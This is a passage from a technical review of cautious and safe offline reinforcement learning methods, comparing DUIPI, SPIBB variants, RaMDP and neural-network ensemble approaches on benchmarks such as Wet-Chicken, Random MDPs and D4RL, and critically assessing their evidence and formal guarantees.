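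The turbine results, like the archery results, are all means. Because the optimum is unknown and there is no measure of spread, readers can't tell how often a policy was poor.

### Wet-Chicken and the claim of robustness

Hans and Udluft were the first of the group to report how policies varied across data sets. They ran 100 trials for each data size and each river. For the 10×10 river, they also plotted histograms of 10,000 policies at each of three caution weights, with each policy based on 40,000 observations. That averages 80 observations per action in each state, but random exploration produces far fewer for the cells near the waterfall.

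On this river, a moderate caution weight (ξ = 0.5) raised both the mean and the 0.1-quantile above those of the standard approach. At ξ = 1, poor policies were even rarer, but the mean was lower. The choice between the two depends on how bad a poor policy would be. A company that can replace a controller within a day might prefer ξ = 0.5, while one that can't might accept the lower mean at ξ = 1.

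The spread in the histograms reflects real differences between policies. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 3 and stay correlated for about ten steps, the average over a policy's 100,000 test steps has a standard error of 0.03, while the histograms run from 5 to 7. Each setting has 10,000 policies, so the shapes of the histograms are also very precise.

The evidence for robustness is narrow. The quantile and the histograms cover only one river size, and for the 20×20 river the paper plots only averages. The quantile curves compare ξ = 0, 0.5 and 1, but the histograms compare ξ = 0, 1 and 2, so they omit ξ = 0.5, the setting that improved both measures. The paper shows all these results in plots without numerical values, so it is hard to tell how large a "considerable" increase was. It also doesn't report CVaR, so the 0.1-quantile could have risen without any improvement in the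 very worst policies.

Hans and Udluft also compared their fast method, DUIPI, with the full-matrix method on the smaller river. Both methods improved on the standard approach, but some of DUIPI's results were not as good as those of the full-matrix method.

### Caution or randomness?

The plotted cautious policies also randomize their actions, while the standard policies always take the same action in a given state. Hans and Udluft say that they left deterministic cautious policies out of the plots for clarity, and that the randomized ones did better in every experiment. Part of the reported gain may therefore come from randomizing, and the plots don't show how much.

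Mixing actions at random can by itself make poor policies rarer. Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 20%, and the standard approach picks the worse one in 30% of data sets. The standard approach then has an average success rate of 41% and a 0.1-quantile of 20%. A program that tosses a coin to choose between the two actions succeeds 35% of the time regardless of the data. Its mean is lower, but its 0.1-quantile is much higher, even though it uses no information about uncertainty or about the actions.

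On the river at ξ = 1, there were also fewer poor policies and the mean was lower. The result at ξ = 0.5 is harder to explain in this way, because there were fewer poor policies but the mean rose.

Comparing different values of ξ can't separate the effect of caution from that of randomness either, because the two rise together. This happened in the two-state problem from the book chapter by Schneegass and colleagues. When they tested the policies on a sample of possible models, the completely random policy had the best 10th-percentile performance.

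Mixing can even raise the mean when a grid cell lumps together states that need different actions. If a cell contains positions on both sides of a goal, a program that always goes left from that cell never reaches the goal from the left side, while one that chooses at random eventually reaches it from either side. The turbine's coarse grid lumps together the most states, and it also gained the most from caution. If scarce data were the only reason for the gain, one might expect the fine grid to benefit most, because it has the fewest observations per cell. The turbine results are compatible with some benefit from mixing, but nobody tested this.

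Archery gives better evidence for caution itself, because the best policy always shoots once it reaches the centre, and mixing actions at that point wastes shots. With 2,500 observations, the cautious policies reached the best possible average in both versions, so they must have shot from the right place nearly every time. The standard policies averaged 0.27 and 0.44, so many of them were still aiming elsewhere.

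To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need two more groups, one of deterministic cautious policies and one of standard policies with as much random mixing as the original cautious ones. Even then, a low score in the deterministic group could come from the point at which the calculation stopped, because those policies may never converge.

### Choosing between finished policies

Hans ran an experiment that did not involve mixing. An engineer has several policies and wants to pick a good one without trying any of them on the plant. A policy can have a high estimated value because its data set happened to be misleading, so the obvious method of comparing estimated values can be unreliable.

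For archery, Hans generated 25 data sets by random exploration and computed a standard policy from each, so all 25 policies were deterministic. He ranked them once by the average of their estimated values over all states, and once by the same average after subtracting three standard deviations from each value. He then ran every policy on the simulated target to find its true score, and repeated the whole procedure 400 times.

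With 300 observations per data set, a policy picked at random scored 0.39 on average. The policy with the highest standard value scored 0.43, and the one with the highest cautious value scored 0.48. With 500 observations, the advantage of choosing by standard value shrank, while choosing by cautious value worked as well as before. With 1,000 or 2,000 observations, the policy with the highest standard value tended to be a poor one that planned to shoot from the edge. At 2,000 observations, good and bad policies had standard values in the same range, but their cautious values rose with their true scores.

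The result was even clearer in the one-dimensional river, where picking the policy with the highest standard value was worse than picking one at random. With 2,000 observations, most policies were nearly optimal, but the few bad ones had the highest standard values because their data contained too few falls. Subtracting the uncertainty corrected for this.

Hans points out that in practice it would usually be better to pool all the observations (7,500, at 300 per data set) and compute one policy from them. The experiment is still useful because it shows that the calculated uncertainty can distinguish reliable values from inflated ones. Subtracting the uncertainty during planning can only help if it does so.

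Ranking policies by cautious value did not always pick good ones. Hans ran the same test on a maze in which the program carries flags to a goal and receives a large penalty if it enters a trap. The shortest route passes next to the trap, and the program sometimes slips sideways when it moves. If a data set contains no slip into the trap from that spot, the shortest route looks safe, and the resulting policy has a higher estimated value than a better policy that takes a longer route. Ranking by cautious value picked good policies with 300 and 500 observations. With 1,000 and 2,000, it tended to pick bad ones, though less consistently than ranking by standard value did.

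A calculation with his prior, which adds 0.01 to the count of every possible outcome, shows how more data can cause this. Suppose the true risk of slipping into the trap is 5% per pass, and the data contain five passes without a slip. With 18 states, the estimated risk is 0.2%, and adding three standard deviations raises it to 5.5%, enough to cover the true risk. After 20 passes without a slip, the same calculation gives only 1.5%. The chance that a data set contains no slip falls from 77% with five passes to 36% with 20, but the data sets without one then produce policies that look both better and more certain than the safe ones. Hans notes that a larger ξ would help, but that with fewer observations the uncertainty could then outweigh the values.

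## Comparisons with other cautious methods on small problems

The Siemens group's first experiments compared cautious policies only with the standard approach, so they do not show whether uncertainty propagation is worth the extra calculation. A cruder rule, such as avoiding any action tried fewer than five times, might work just as well. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) compared DUIPI with several simpler methods. A longer paper by Scholl and colleagues adds a test of formal guarantees. Both papers build on Scholl's master's thesis, *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2021). Udluft, who helped to develop DUIPI, advised the thesis and co-authored both papers, so the results that go against DUIPI do not come from a rival group.

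### Two families of methods

All these methods aim at safe policy improvement, which means finding a policy that is very unlikely to be much worse than the behaviour policy. Scholl and colleagues divide them into two families. Methods in one family lower the value of uncertain actions:

- **DUIPI** subtracts ξ standard deviations from each Q-value.
- **RaMDP** (reward-adjusted MDP) subtracts κ/√N from the estimated reward of an action with N tries, where the user sets κ. It then plans in the same way as the standard approach.
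- **R-MIN** gives every action with N∧ or fewer tries the lowest value that is possible in the problem. It reverses R-MAX, an exploration method that gives such actions the highest possible value.

Methods in the other family limit how far the new policy can depart from the behaviour policy. Laroche and colleagues introduced the two SPIBB methods (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), and Nadjahi and colleagues introduced Soft-SPIBB:

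- **Π_b-SPIBB** copies the behaviour policy's probability for every action with N∧ or fewer tries. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the other actions.
- **Π≤b-SPIBB** can also lower the probability of a rarely tried action, but never raises it.
- **Soft-SPIBB** can change any probability, within a budget ε for each state: Σₐ e(s, a) |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε. Here e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so changes to rarely tried actions use up more of the budget.

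Suppose the data contain 100 visits to a state with four actions:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tries | 4 | 56 | 36 | 4 |
| Behaviour policy | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

D looks best but has only four tries. If this is the only decision, and single rewards have a standard deviation of 2, the methods choose the actions with these probabilities:

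| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard approach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DUIPI, ξ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RaMDP, κ = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R-MIN, N∧ = 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Π_b-SPIBB, N∧ = 5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB, N∧ = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

(The Soft-SPIBB row uses the error bound for a problem with 50 states and δ = 1.)

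DUIPI values D at 1.69 and C at 2.32, so it chooses C. If D's rewards had a standard deviation of only 0.5, four tries would be better evidence, and DUIPI would value D at 3.42 and choose it. The other methods would make the same choice as before, because they measure uncertainty only by the number of tries.

The two families differ most when every action in a state is poorly known. A method that lowers values still has to pick an action and may pick a bad one. A SPIBB method copies the behaviour policy instead, which is a good choice if that policy already works well. But SPIBB requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, while DUIPI can work without them.

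### Results on Random MDPs and Wet-Chicken

Scholl and colleagues ran each method 10,000 times on Random MDPs, with a strong behaviour policy (η = 0.9), and 10,000 times on the 5×5 river. They reported the mean score and the 1% CVaR, which here is the average of the worst 100 runs. They also included Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, a new variant of Soft-SPIBB that uses up the budget only when it raises an action's probability. The scores appear only in plots, but the text describes how the methods ranked:

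| Method | Random MDPs, mean | Random MDPs, worst 1% | River, mean | River, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard approach | Fairly good | Worst overall | Among the lowest | Too low to appear in the plot |
| DUIPI | Joint best from 20 trajectories | Very poor below 100 trajectories, best above | Among the lowest | Better than RaMDP and R-MIN |
| RaMDP | Joint best from 20 trajectories | Very poor, especially with little data | Best | Behind the SPIBB methods |
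| R-MIN | Poor with little data, then catches up | Very poor, especially with little data | Very poor with little data, then improves | Behind the SPIBB methods |
| Π_b-SPIBB and Π≤b-SPIBB | Lowest | Good even with little data | Good | Good |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Just behind DUIPI and RaMDP | Best of the SPIBB methods | Close to RaMDP | Best |

The ranking of DUIPI in the last column comes from Scholl's thesis.

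Most of these differences are too large to be due to chance. On Random MDPs, Scholl calculated standard errors below 0.001 for the means and between 0.003 and 0.006 for the 1% CVaR, on a scale where 0 is the behaviour policy and 1 the best policy. The river results are less precise, with standard errors between 0.2 and 0.7 for the 1% CVaR of the standard approach, RaMDP and R-MIN, where the behaviour policy scores 29.8.

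The standard approach usually finds a good policy on Random MDPs but sometimes finds a very bad one. Laroche and colleagues saw the same pattern, as did Nadjahi and colleagues. In Nadjahi and colleagues' experiment with η = 0.9, the standard approach and RaMDP had the highest means, but neither was safe in the worst 1% of runs. The three studies don't confirm this independently, because they share the Random MDPs generator and Scholl built on the code that Nadjahi and colleagues had published.

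The ranking by mean also depends on whether the test includes the second goal. In Laroche and colleagues' experiment with η = 0.9, which did not include it, Π≤b-SPIBB had the highest mean. The later studies added the goal, and both original SPIBB methods fell behind. A method that copies the behaviour policy on rarely tried actions will often miss this goal. Nadjahi and colleagues added it partly to show that Soft-SPIBB is less conservative than SPIBB.

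DUIPI, which calculates variances, and RaMDP, which uses simple counts, both lower the value of uncertain actions, so they give the closest comparison between the two approaches. On Random MDPs their means were similar, but with 100 or more trajectories DUIPI's worst policies were much better. On the river, RaMDP had the higher mean and DUIPI again had the better worst 1%. So given enough data, calculating variances improved the worst results on both problems, but it did not give a higher mean than using counts on either.

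DUIPI's low mean on the river is surprising, because the randomness there varies from place to place, which should favour a method that calculates variances. Scholl and colleagues suggest that DUIPI has trouble estimating the variance in this problem. This may be because it tends to overestimate uncertainty when all values are high. Suppose an action has led five times to an outcome worth 30 and five times to one worth 32, both plausible values for the river. The estimated probability of each outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the Q-value's standard deviation should be about 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. DUIPI multiplies the errors by 30 and 32 instead of by the difference between them, and gets 6.6. At ξ = 0.5, it would subtract 3.3 from the action's value, which is more than the difference between the outcomes. The penalty would then mostly reflect the number of tries, as it does in RaMDP.

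### Actions that never occur in the data

The original version of DUIPI could choose untried actions, because its Dirichlet prior supplies estimates for them too. Scholl used a prior of 0.1 for every possible next state. In a problem with 50 states, an untried action therefore has an estimated 2% chance of leading to each state, as if it moved the program to a random one. The original goal in Random MDPs is hard to reach from the start, so moving to a random state can easily look like an improvement.

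Suppose arriving in any of the 50 states is worth 0.6. The untried action then has a Q-value of 0.60, and the errors in its probabilities give a standard deviation of about 0.24. At ξ = 0.1 its cautious value is 0.58, so it would rank above a well-known action worth 0.55. At ξ = 0.5 its cautious value is 0.48, so it would rank below that action.

Scholl added a rule to DUIPI that gives untried actions zero probability wherever possible. The rule made a large difference to performance on Random MDPs, and all the DUIPI results in the table above include it. It also lowered the best caution weight on this benchmark, where Scholl chose ξ = 0.5 for the original version but only 0.1 for the corrected one. Much of the original version's caution was therefore probably needed just to keep the policy away from untried actions.

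The corrected method lowers the values of uncertain actions and also forbids some of them. The rule still allows an action with a single lucky try, so it does not replace the penalty. But the penalty is small at ξ = 0.1, and it is unclear how much of DUIPI's advantage over the standard approach comes from it. The standard approach uses plain counting, so it differs from DUIPI in its prior as well as in its caution. Isolating the penalty's effect would require running DUIPI at ξ = 0 with the same prior and rule.

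### Settings chosen on the test problem

Every cautious method here has a setting that controls how cautious it is. For each value of each setting, Scholl plotted the distribution of the policies' true scores over at least 10,000 runs. He gave most weight to how often a policy scored below the behaviour policy, and then looked for good overall performance. The choices were:

| Method | Setting | Random MDPs | River |
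|---|---|---|---|
| DUIPI | ξ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| RaMDP | κ | 0.05 | 2 |
| R-MIN | N∧ | 3 | 3 |
| Π_b-SPIBB and Π≤b-SPIBB | N∧ | 10 | 7 |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | ε | 2 | 1 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | ε | 1 | 0.5 |

(Approx-Soft-SPIBB is a fast approximate version of Soft-SPIBB.)

With so many runs, choosing the setting with the best results hardly inflates the reported means, but the search requires access to the true environment. Scholl argues that tuned settings are fairer than guesses, and they do give the cautious methods an equal chance against each other. The standard approach has no setting to tune, though, so only the cautious methods benefited from knowledge of the true environment.

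A wrong guess at the parameter matters more for some methods than for others. The best κ was 40 times as large on the river as on Random MDPs, partly because κ is in units of reward and the river gives a reward of up to 4 at every step, while Random MDPs give a reward of 1 only once. The best ξ differed by a factor of five, and the best thresholds on the number of tries hardly differed. Two benchmarks are too few to show that a threshold of 7 or 10 would work elsewhere, but those values give an engineer a starting point.

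RaMDP can be very sensitive to the value of its parameter κ. On Laroche and colleagues' gridworld, it worked very well at κ = 0.003. At 0.002 or less it behaved like the standard approach, and at 0.004 or more it stayed where data were plentiful instead of heading for the goal. On Random MDPs, Nadjahi and colleagues found that it stopped heading for the goal at κ = 0.0035 or more. Scholl used 0.05 on the same benchmark, which is far above that limit, so the two implementations probably scale the penalty differently. A value of κ from one paper therefore cannot safely be reused in another program.

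Too much caution also affects the two families differently. As N∧ rises or ε falls, a SPIBB method approaches the behaviour policy, so an overcautious setting loses only the improvement the data would have allowed. An overcautious RaMDP policy can be much worse than the behaviour policy, because it avoids the goal altogether. The archery results at ξ = 5 show that uncertainty propagation has the same weakness. Anyone who cannot test a policy before using it therefore has a strong reason to prefer a method that falls back on the behaviour policy.

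### What the formal guarantees require

An engineer who can't tune a setting on the true environment might instead choose it to meet a formal guarantee. For Π_b-SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the behaviour policy, where

ζ = [4 V_max / (1 − γ)] × √[(2 / N∧) ln(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ)]

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible size of a policy's value. (Their full formula also subtracts the improvement that the estimated model predicts.)

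Π_b-SPIBB can change an action's probability in a state only after the action has been tried there N∧ times. Scholl and colleagues calculated N∧ for the 5×5 river, with 25 states, five actions, γ = 0.95 and V_max of about 20. They allowed a loss of 8, which would reduce a behaviour policy worth 29.5 to 21.5. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2.07 million tries, though they print 1,832,114, which is the result for δ = 0.95. They left Π_b-SPIBB out of their test of guarantees because it would need so many tries.

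At N∧ = 7, the value that worked well on the river, the same formula allows a loss of more than 4,000. Returns on the river can only lie between 0 and 80, so the guarantee is true but rules nothing out. SPIBB's good results in the worst 1% of runs are experimental evidence that it is safe on these problems, but the theorem provides no further evidence at this setting.

Part of the difficulty is the term 2^|S|, which comes from allowing for every possible pattern of errors across the next states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove it by treating an action with many outcomes as a series of two-way choices. On the river, this step would roughly halve the required number of tries, to about a million. They also use a more exact bound for two-way choices, which reduces the number further.

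### The error in the Soft-SPIBB proof

Nadjahi and colleagues also published a guarantee for Soft-SPIBB, but its proof relies on an assumption that usually fails. They assume that the average error bound at the next step is less than 1/γ times the bound at the current step. In other words, a well-known action should not lead to actions that are much less well known.

Scholl and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the assumption. A state has one action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the data contain 100 visits to the first state and n is 2, each final state has about 50. The error bound is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, so it is about √2 = 1.41 times as large in the final states. The assumption allows a factor of only 1/γ, which is 1.05 when γ = 0.95. With n final states the factor is at least √n, so even two final states violate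 the assumption for any γ above 0.71. The assumption fails in the same way whenever the data lead from one state to several. On Random MDPs, they found no behaviour policy and data set that satisfied the assumption for any discount factor above 0.6.

The error removes Soft-SPIBB's guarantee, but its policies can still be good, and the method did well in the experiments. Scholl and colleagues repaired the theory by requiring that, in every state, the new policy's actions have at least as high an average return as the behaviour policy's, based on the returns that followed those actions in the data. The resulting method, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, produces a policy that is at most εG_max/(1 − γ) worse than the behaviour policy with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest possible size of a return.

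On the river, G_max is 40 once the rewards are shifted to centre the returns on zero. Limiting the loss to 8 therefore requires ε = 0.01, a hundredth of the value of 1 that the researchers chose for performance. The proof also assumes that the returns for each action are independent, but returns from a single long run overlap. When Scholl discarded data until the correlation was at most about 0.01, the policies became only a little worse.

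### Testing the guarantees

Scholl and colleagues then ran the methods on the river with settings that gave useful guarantees at a 99% level. For DUIPI this meant ξ = 2.33. The behaviour policy now chose a random action in 20% of steps and was worth 29.5. They tested Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB with two error bounds. Hoeffding's bound uses only the number of tries, while the bound of Maurer and Pontil also uses the variance of the observed returns. The table shows the 1% CVaR over 10,000 runs:

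| Steps of data | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, Maurer and Pontil | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The lower bound for both versions of Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is 21.5 in every row. The best possible policy is worth 43.1.

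With up to 50,000 steps of data, DUIPI reproduced the behaviour policy without its random actions. With 500,000 steps, it performed far better than the alternatives, and its lower bound was close to its actual performance. But 500,000 steps is an average of 4,000 tries for each action in each of only 25 states, and an engineer with that much data would have little need for caution.

Using the variance of the returns also helped Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, especially when the policy had to come with a guarantee and there was plenty of data. With a million steps, Maurer and Pontil's bound, which uses this variance, raised the 1% CVaR from 32.1 to 35.4 without weakening the guarantee. The bound made no significant difference when the researchers tuned the settings for performance instead.

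None of the 10,000 runs in any row fell below its lower bound, although a 99% guarantee would allow about 100 failures per row. This is reassuring because DUIPI's guarantee depends on its approximations and on normally distributed Q-values, but the result comes from a single environment. DUIPI tends to overestimate uncertainty when all values are high, which may have made its bound safer on the river than it would be elsewhere. Where an action recurs many times, DUIPI can underestimate uncertainty, and the same ξ would then give less protection than intended.

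## Comparisons with neural networks and fixed data sets

On the 5×5 river, a program can count how often it has tried each action in each cell. A walking robot's state consists of joint angles and speeds, which vary continuously, so the program almost never encounters the same state twice and a table of counts would be nearly empty. Researchers instead use neural networks, which generalise from the states in the data to similar ones. But a network gives an answer for every state, however far from the data, and the answer alone does not show how reliable it is.

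### Estimating uncertainty without counts

Many methods use an ensemble, a group of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Training makes their predictions similar where data are plentiful. Where data are scarce, the predictions depend more on the starting weights and tend to differ, so the standard deviation across the ensemble can serve as a measure of uncertainty. This uncertainty is about a single step if the networks predict the next state, and about the whole future return if they predict Q-values.

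Disagreement between the networks is only a rough substitute for estimation uncertainty. If the only shot from one corner of the archery target was a lucky hit, every network may learn that shots from that corner hit. The networks all give the same wrong answer, much as plain counting gives a variance of zero after two hits in two tries.

*Know what it does not know* (Smit, 2021) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty with a network. One of them, dropout, switches off random parts of a network and measures how much the prediction changes. The result depended heavily on how many parts were off, which the user has to choose. Another method gave uncertainties on a scale unrelated to the predictions, so the user had to rescale them by hand. A caution weight of 2 can therefore make a policy much more cautious with one estimator than with another.

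### Separating ignorance from chance

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and each draw from that distribution is a complete model of the environment. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) adds a random input that the simulation redraws at every step. The distribution over weights then represents estimation uncertainty, and the random input represents environmental chance.

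To separate the two, they draw 50 sets of weights and simulate 25 runs of the policy with each. Averaging the 25 runs removes most of the chance, so the spread of the 50 averages mainly reflects estimation uncertainty. The calculation rests on the law of total variance:

total variance = variance of the models' averages + average variance within a model

Suppose the cost at some step has a total variance of 100, of which 91 comes from randomness within each model. The remaining 9 is estimation uncertainty, which gives a standard deviation of 3. A planner that penalises all variation would use a standard deviation of 10. With only 25 runs per model, the randomness left in the averages would add 91/25 = 3.64 to the variance of 9, so the estimated standard deviation would be about 3.6 instead of 3.

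The planner then minimises the expected cost plus β times this standard deviation, summed over 100 steps. Depeweg and colleagues tested it on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator Hein and colleagues designed to resemble industrial control. The behaviour policy kept two of the three control variables mostly between 40 and 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, so the data did not cover large parts of the state space.

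The new planner achieved a better trade-off between cost in the simulator and the accuracy of the model's predictions than a planner that penalised all variation. As β rose, making the planner more cautious, the predictions became more accurate but the average cost also rose. More accurate predictions are useful to an engineer who has to approve a policy before trying it. In the archery results, by contrast, moderate caution improved average performance.

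### The uncertainty Bellman equation

Simulating 1,250 runs for every starting state is slow. A recursion avoids this by computing the variance of long-run returns from the uncertainty at each step. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* gives it for episodes of fixed length without discounting:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + Σₛ′,ₐ′ P̄(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) u(s′, a′)

Here ν(s, a) is the local uncertainty, which comes from errors in the reward and transition probabilities of that one step, and P̄ is the average transition probability over the plausible models. The equation has the same form as the one for Q-values, with uncertainties in place of rewards, so a network can learn u the same way another network learns Q.

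The recursion adds variances, not standard deviations. Suppose a route has ten rewards with independent errors, each with a variance of 0.1. The total has a variance of 1 and therefore a standard deviation of 1, whereas adding the ten standard deviations would give 3.2. Methods that subtract a penalty from every reward, such as RaMDP, in effect add the standard deviations, so they penalise long routes too much when errors are independent.

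The solution u is an upper bound on the true variance, and it can be far too high. Suppose a program has a 60% or 70% chance of reaching a second state, where it has a 40% or 50% chance of earning 100. Otherwise it earns nothing. All four combinations are equally plausible, so the starting state is worth 24, 28, 30 or 35, with a variance of 15.7. These probabilities come from an example by Luis and colleagues, and the methods give:

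| Calculation | Variance at the start |
|---|---|
| Exact | 15.7 |
| Original uncertainty Bellman equation | 176 |
| Tighter bound by Zhou and colleagues | 21.3 |
| Recursion of Luis and colleagues | 15.7 |
| DUIPI | 15.6 |

(DUIPI does well here because only one of the possible next states has any value.)

Luis and colleagues obtain the exact figure by defining the local uncertainty differently. They take the variance of the next state's value under the average model, which reflects both chance and uncertainty about the model, and subtract the average variance within each plausible model, which reflects only chance. In the example, this gives 460.7 − 461.3 = −0.6. The second state's value has a variance of 25 and the average chance of reaching that state is 65%, so the total is −0.6 + 0.65 × 25 = 15.7.

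The researchers could not use this exact version with neural networks because the local uncertainties were often around 0.001, too small to train a network on. They instead used the variance across an ensemble of Q-values. That variance already includes uncertainty about all future steps, and the recursion adds it up again over those steps. If the ensemble disagreed equally everywhere and the discount factor was 0.99, the resulting standard deviation would be about seven times the ensemble's own. The version in their offline experiments is therefore a deliberately loose upper bound, and it penalises uncertainty much more strongly.

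### What a D4RL score measures

Most offline comparisons use D4RL, a public collection of fixed data sets. The most common ones come from three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each robot there are data from random actions, from a partly trained policy ("medium"), from that policy's training history ("medium-replay") and from a mixture of medium and expert policies ("medium-expert"). A program learns from one data set without touching the simulator, and the researchers then run its policy in the simulator that produced the data. The score is

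100 × (return − return of random actions) / (return of an expert − return of random actions)

averaged over a few episodes and a few random seeds. It is a mean return, so it can hide bad runs. In the experiments of Luis and colleagues, one method scored 93.7 on a Walker2d data set with a standard deviation of 25.6 over five seeds. Four runs at about 106 and one at about 42 would give roughly these figures.

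Changing the seed also changes only the training, because the data set stays the same. Scholl's experiments drew 10,000 new data sets and looked at the worst 1% of policies, which is impossible with a D4RL score. The D4RL simulator stays the same after training too. A higher D4RL score is therefore evidence of better average performance from that data set, but it is little evidence of how policies perform in the worst cases or under changed conditions.

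### Risk-neutral and cautious objectives compared

Luis and colleagues compared a risk-neutral objective with cautious ones using the same program, so most other details were the same. They trained an ensemble of five dynamics models on each of 12 D4RL data sets, and trained separate Q-value networks on simulated experience from each model. The risk-neutral version maximised the average of the Q-values. The cautious versions subtracted one standard deviation from that average, using either the plain standard deviation across the networks or the larger one from the recursion. They ran each version with five seeds per data set and ten evaluation episodes per seed.

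They ran everything twice. In one set of runs, each dynamics model had one Q-value network. In the other, each model had two and the program used the lower of their two values, a common guard against overestimation. The table shows average scores:

| Objective | One network per model | Lower of two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average Q-value | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Average minus plain standard deviation | 55.8 | 72.7 |
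| Average minus standard deviation from the recursion | 70.4 | 70.2 |

With one network per model, the recursion raised the average score by more than 21 points. Taking the lower of two networks' estimates instead gave a slightly larger gain, from 48.8 to 70.7, without any variance calculation. The "risk-neutral" row in the last column is already cautious because it uses the lower estimate. Adding the plain penalty to this raised the score by two more points, and adding the recursion didn't raise it. So caution helped a great deal, but this crude form of it was enough to get most of the gain.

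The recursion's strong result in the first column may also come from a larger penalty, since all versions used a caution weight of 1 and the recursion gives larger standard deviations. The researchers blame this for its weaker result in the last column and suggest that a smaller weight would help there. They did not test the plain standard deviation with a larger weight, so the experiment does not show whether the recursion applies the penalty in better places or just makes it larger everywhere.

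The gain was uneven across robots, with Hopper accounting for about three quarters of the total. With one network per model, the recursion raised the average from 36.5 to 85.5 on Hopper and from 55.1 to 69.4 on Walker2d, but only from 54.8 to 56.2 on HalfCheetah.

Programming details can matter as much as caution. MOPO, an older method that subtracts a model's predicted uncertainty from each reward, averaged 49.4 when other researchers ran its original code and 66.8 when Luis and colleagues rewrote it within their own program.

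### Planning against the worst model in an ensemble

In each update, the method in Lin, Fu and colleagues' *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (RRPI, 2026) uses whichever prediction from its ensemble of dynamics models leads to the lowest value, with no explicit penalty. This lowers the value estimate where the models disagree and changes it little where they agree. A second term keeps each new policy close to the previous one, which makes training more stable.

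RRPI averaged 89.1 over 18 D4RL data sets with four seeds each, the highest score in the comparison. PMDB, a 2022 method that optimizes performance at a low percentile of the plausible models, averaged 88.2. RRPI scored higher on 11 of the 18 data sets, but its lead in the average comes from Walker2d medium-replay, where it scored 96.4 against PMDB's 79.9. Without that data set, both methods average 88.6. Lin and colleagues took the scores of most other methods from the original papers, so differences in implementation may account for some of the gaps.

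Their ablation is more informative because it changes only one part of the program, replacing the worst model with a randomly chosen one. Scores fell on all 18 data sets, by 1.2% to 71.9%, with a median of about 10%. The standard deviation between seeds also rose on every data set, in one case by a factor of 34. A standard deviation from four seeds is very imprecise, but a rise in all 18 cases is unlikely to be chance. Choosing the worst model therefore improved both the average score and the consistency of training.

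The paper attributes RRPI's lead over PMDB to better resilience under "extreme transition perturbations". The experiments do not test this, since every policy ran in the simulator that had produced its data. The ablation also does not show why choosing the lowest value helps. It may protect the policy from errors in the dynamics models, or it may only lower Q-values that are too high for some other reason.

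### What happens when the model is perfect

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished between these explanations by replacing the learned dynamics model with the true simulator and keeping the rest of the training procedure the same. This also removed the uncertainty penalty, because a perfect model has no uncertainty, but on the usual view the penalty only corrects for model errors and was no longer needed. If model errors were the only problem, scores should have risen.

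Scores collapsed on two of the three robots. The table averages results over three data sets per robot, with six seeds each. MOBILE is a leading method that penalises uncertainty about the dynamics, and RAVL is the researchers' alternative.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
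| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

This happens because these programs use the model to simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from states in the data. They keep simulations short because errors build up over long ones. Some states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states, can then occur only at the end of a simulation. The program uses their Q-values to update the Q-value of the previous state, but it never tries an action from them, so it never corrects their Q-values. If one of these is too high, the policy learns to move toward that state and the error spreads to earlier states.

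Experiments in a simple two-dimensional world, where the correct values were known, confirmed the explanation. Training with 10-step simulations, when a full episode has 30 steps, made the Q-values grow without limit even though the model was perfect. Supplying the correct values for edge-of-reach states solved the problem completely, although this affected only 0.4% of the states in training. On the robots, the model's predicted rewards could not explain the exploding Q-values, because they stayed below 10 and would have had to be around 100 million.

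Penalties on model uncertainty help with this problem only incidentally, because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where a dynamics model is usually least certain. RAVL drops the penalty on the dynamics and instead takes the lowest prediction from an ensemble of Q-value networks. This keeps values low for states the program has never updated, and it works with either model.

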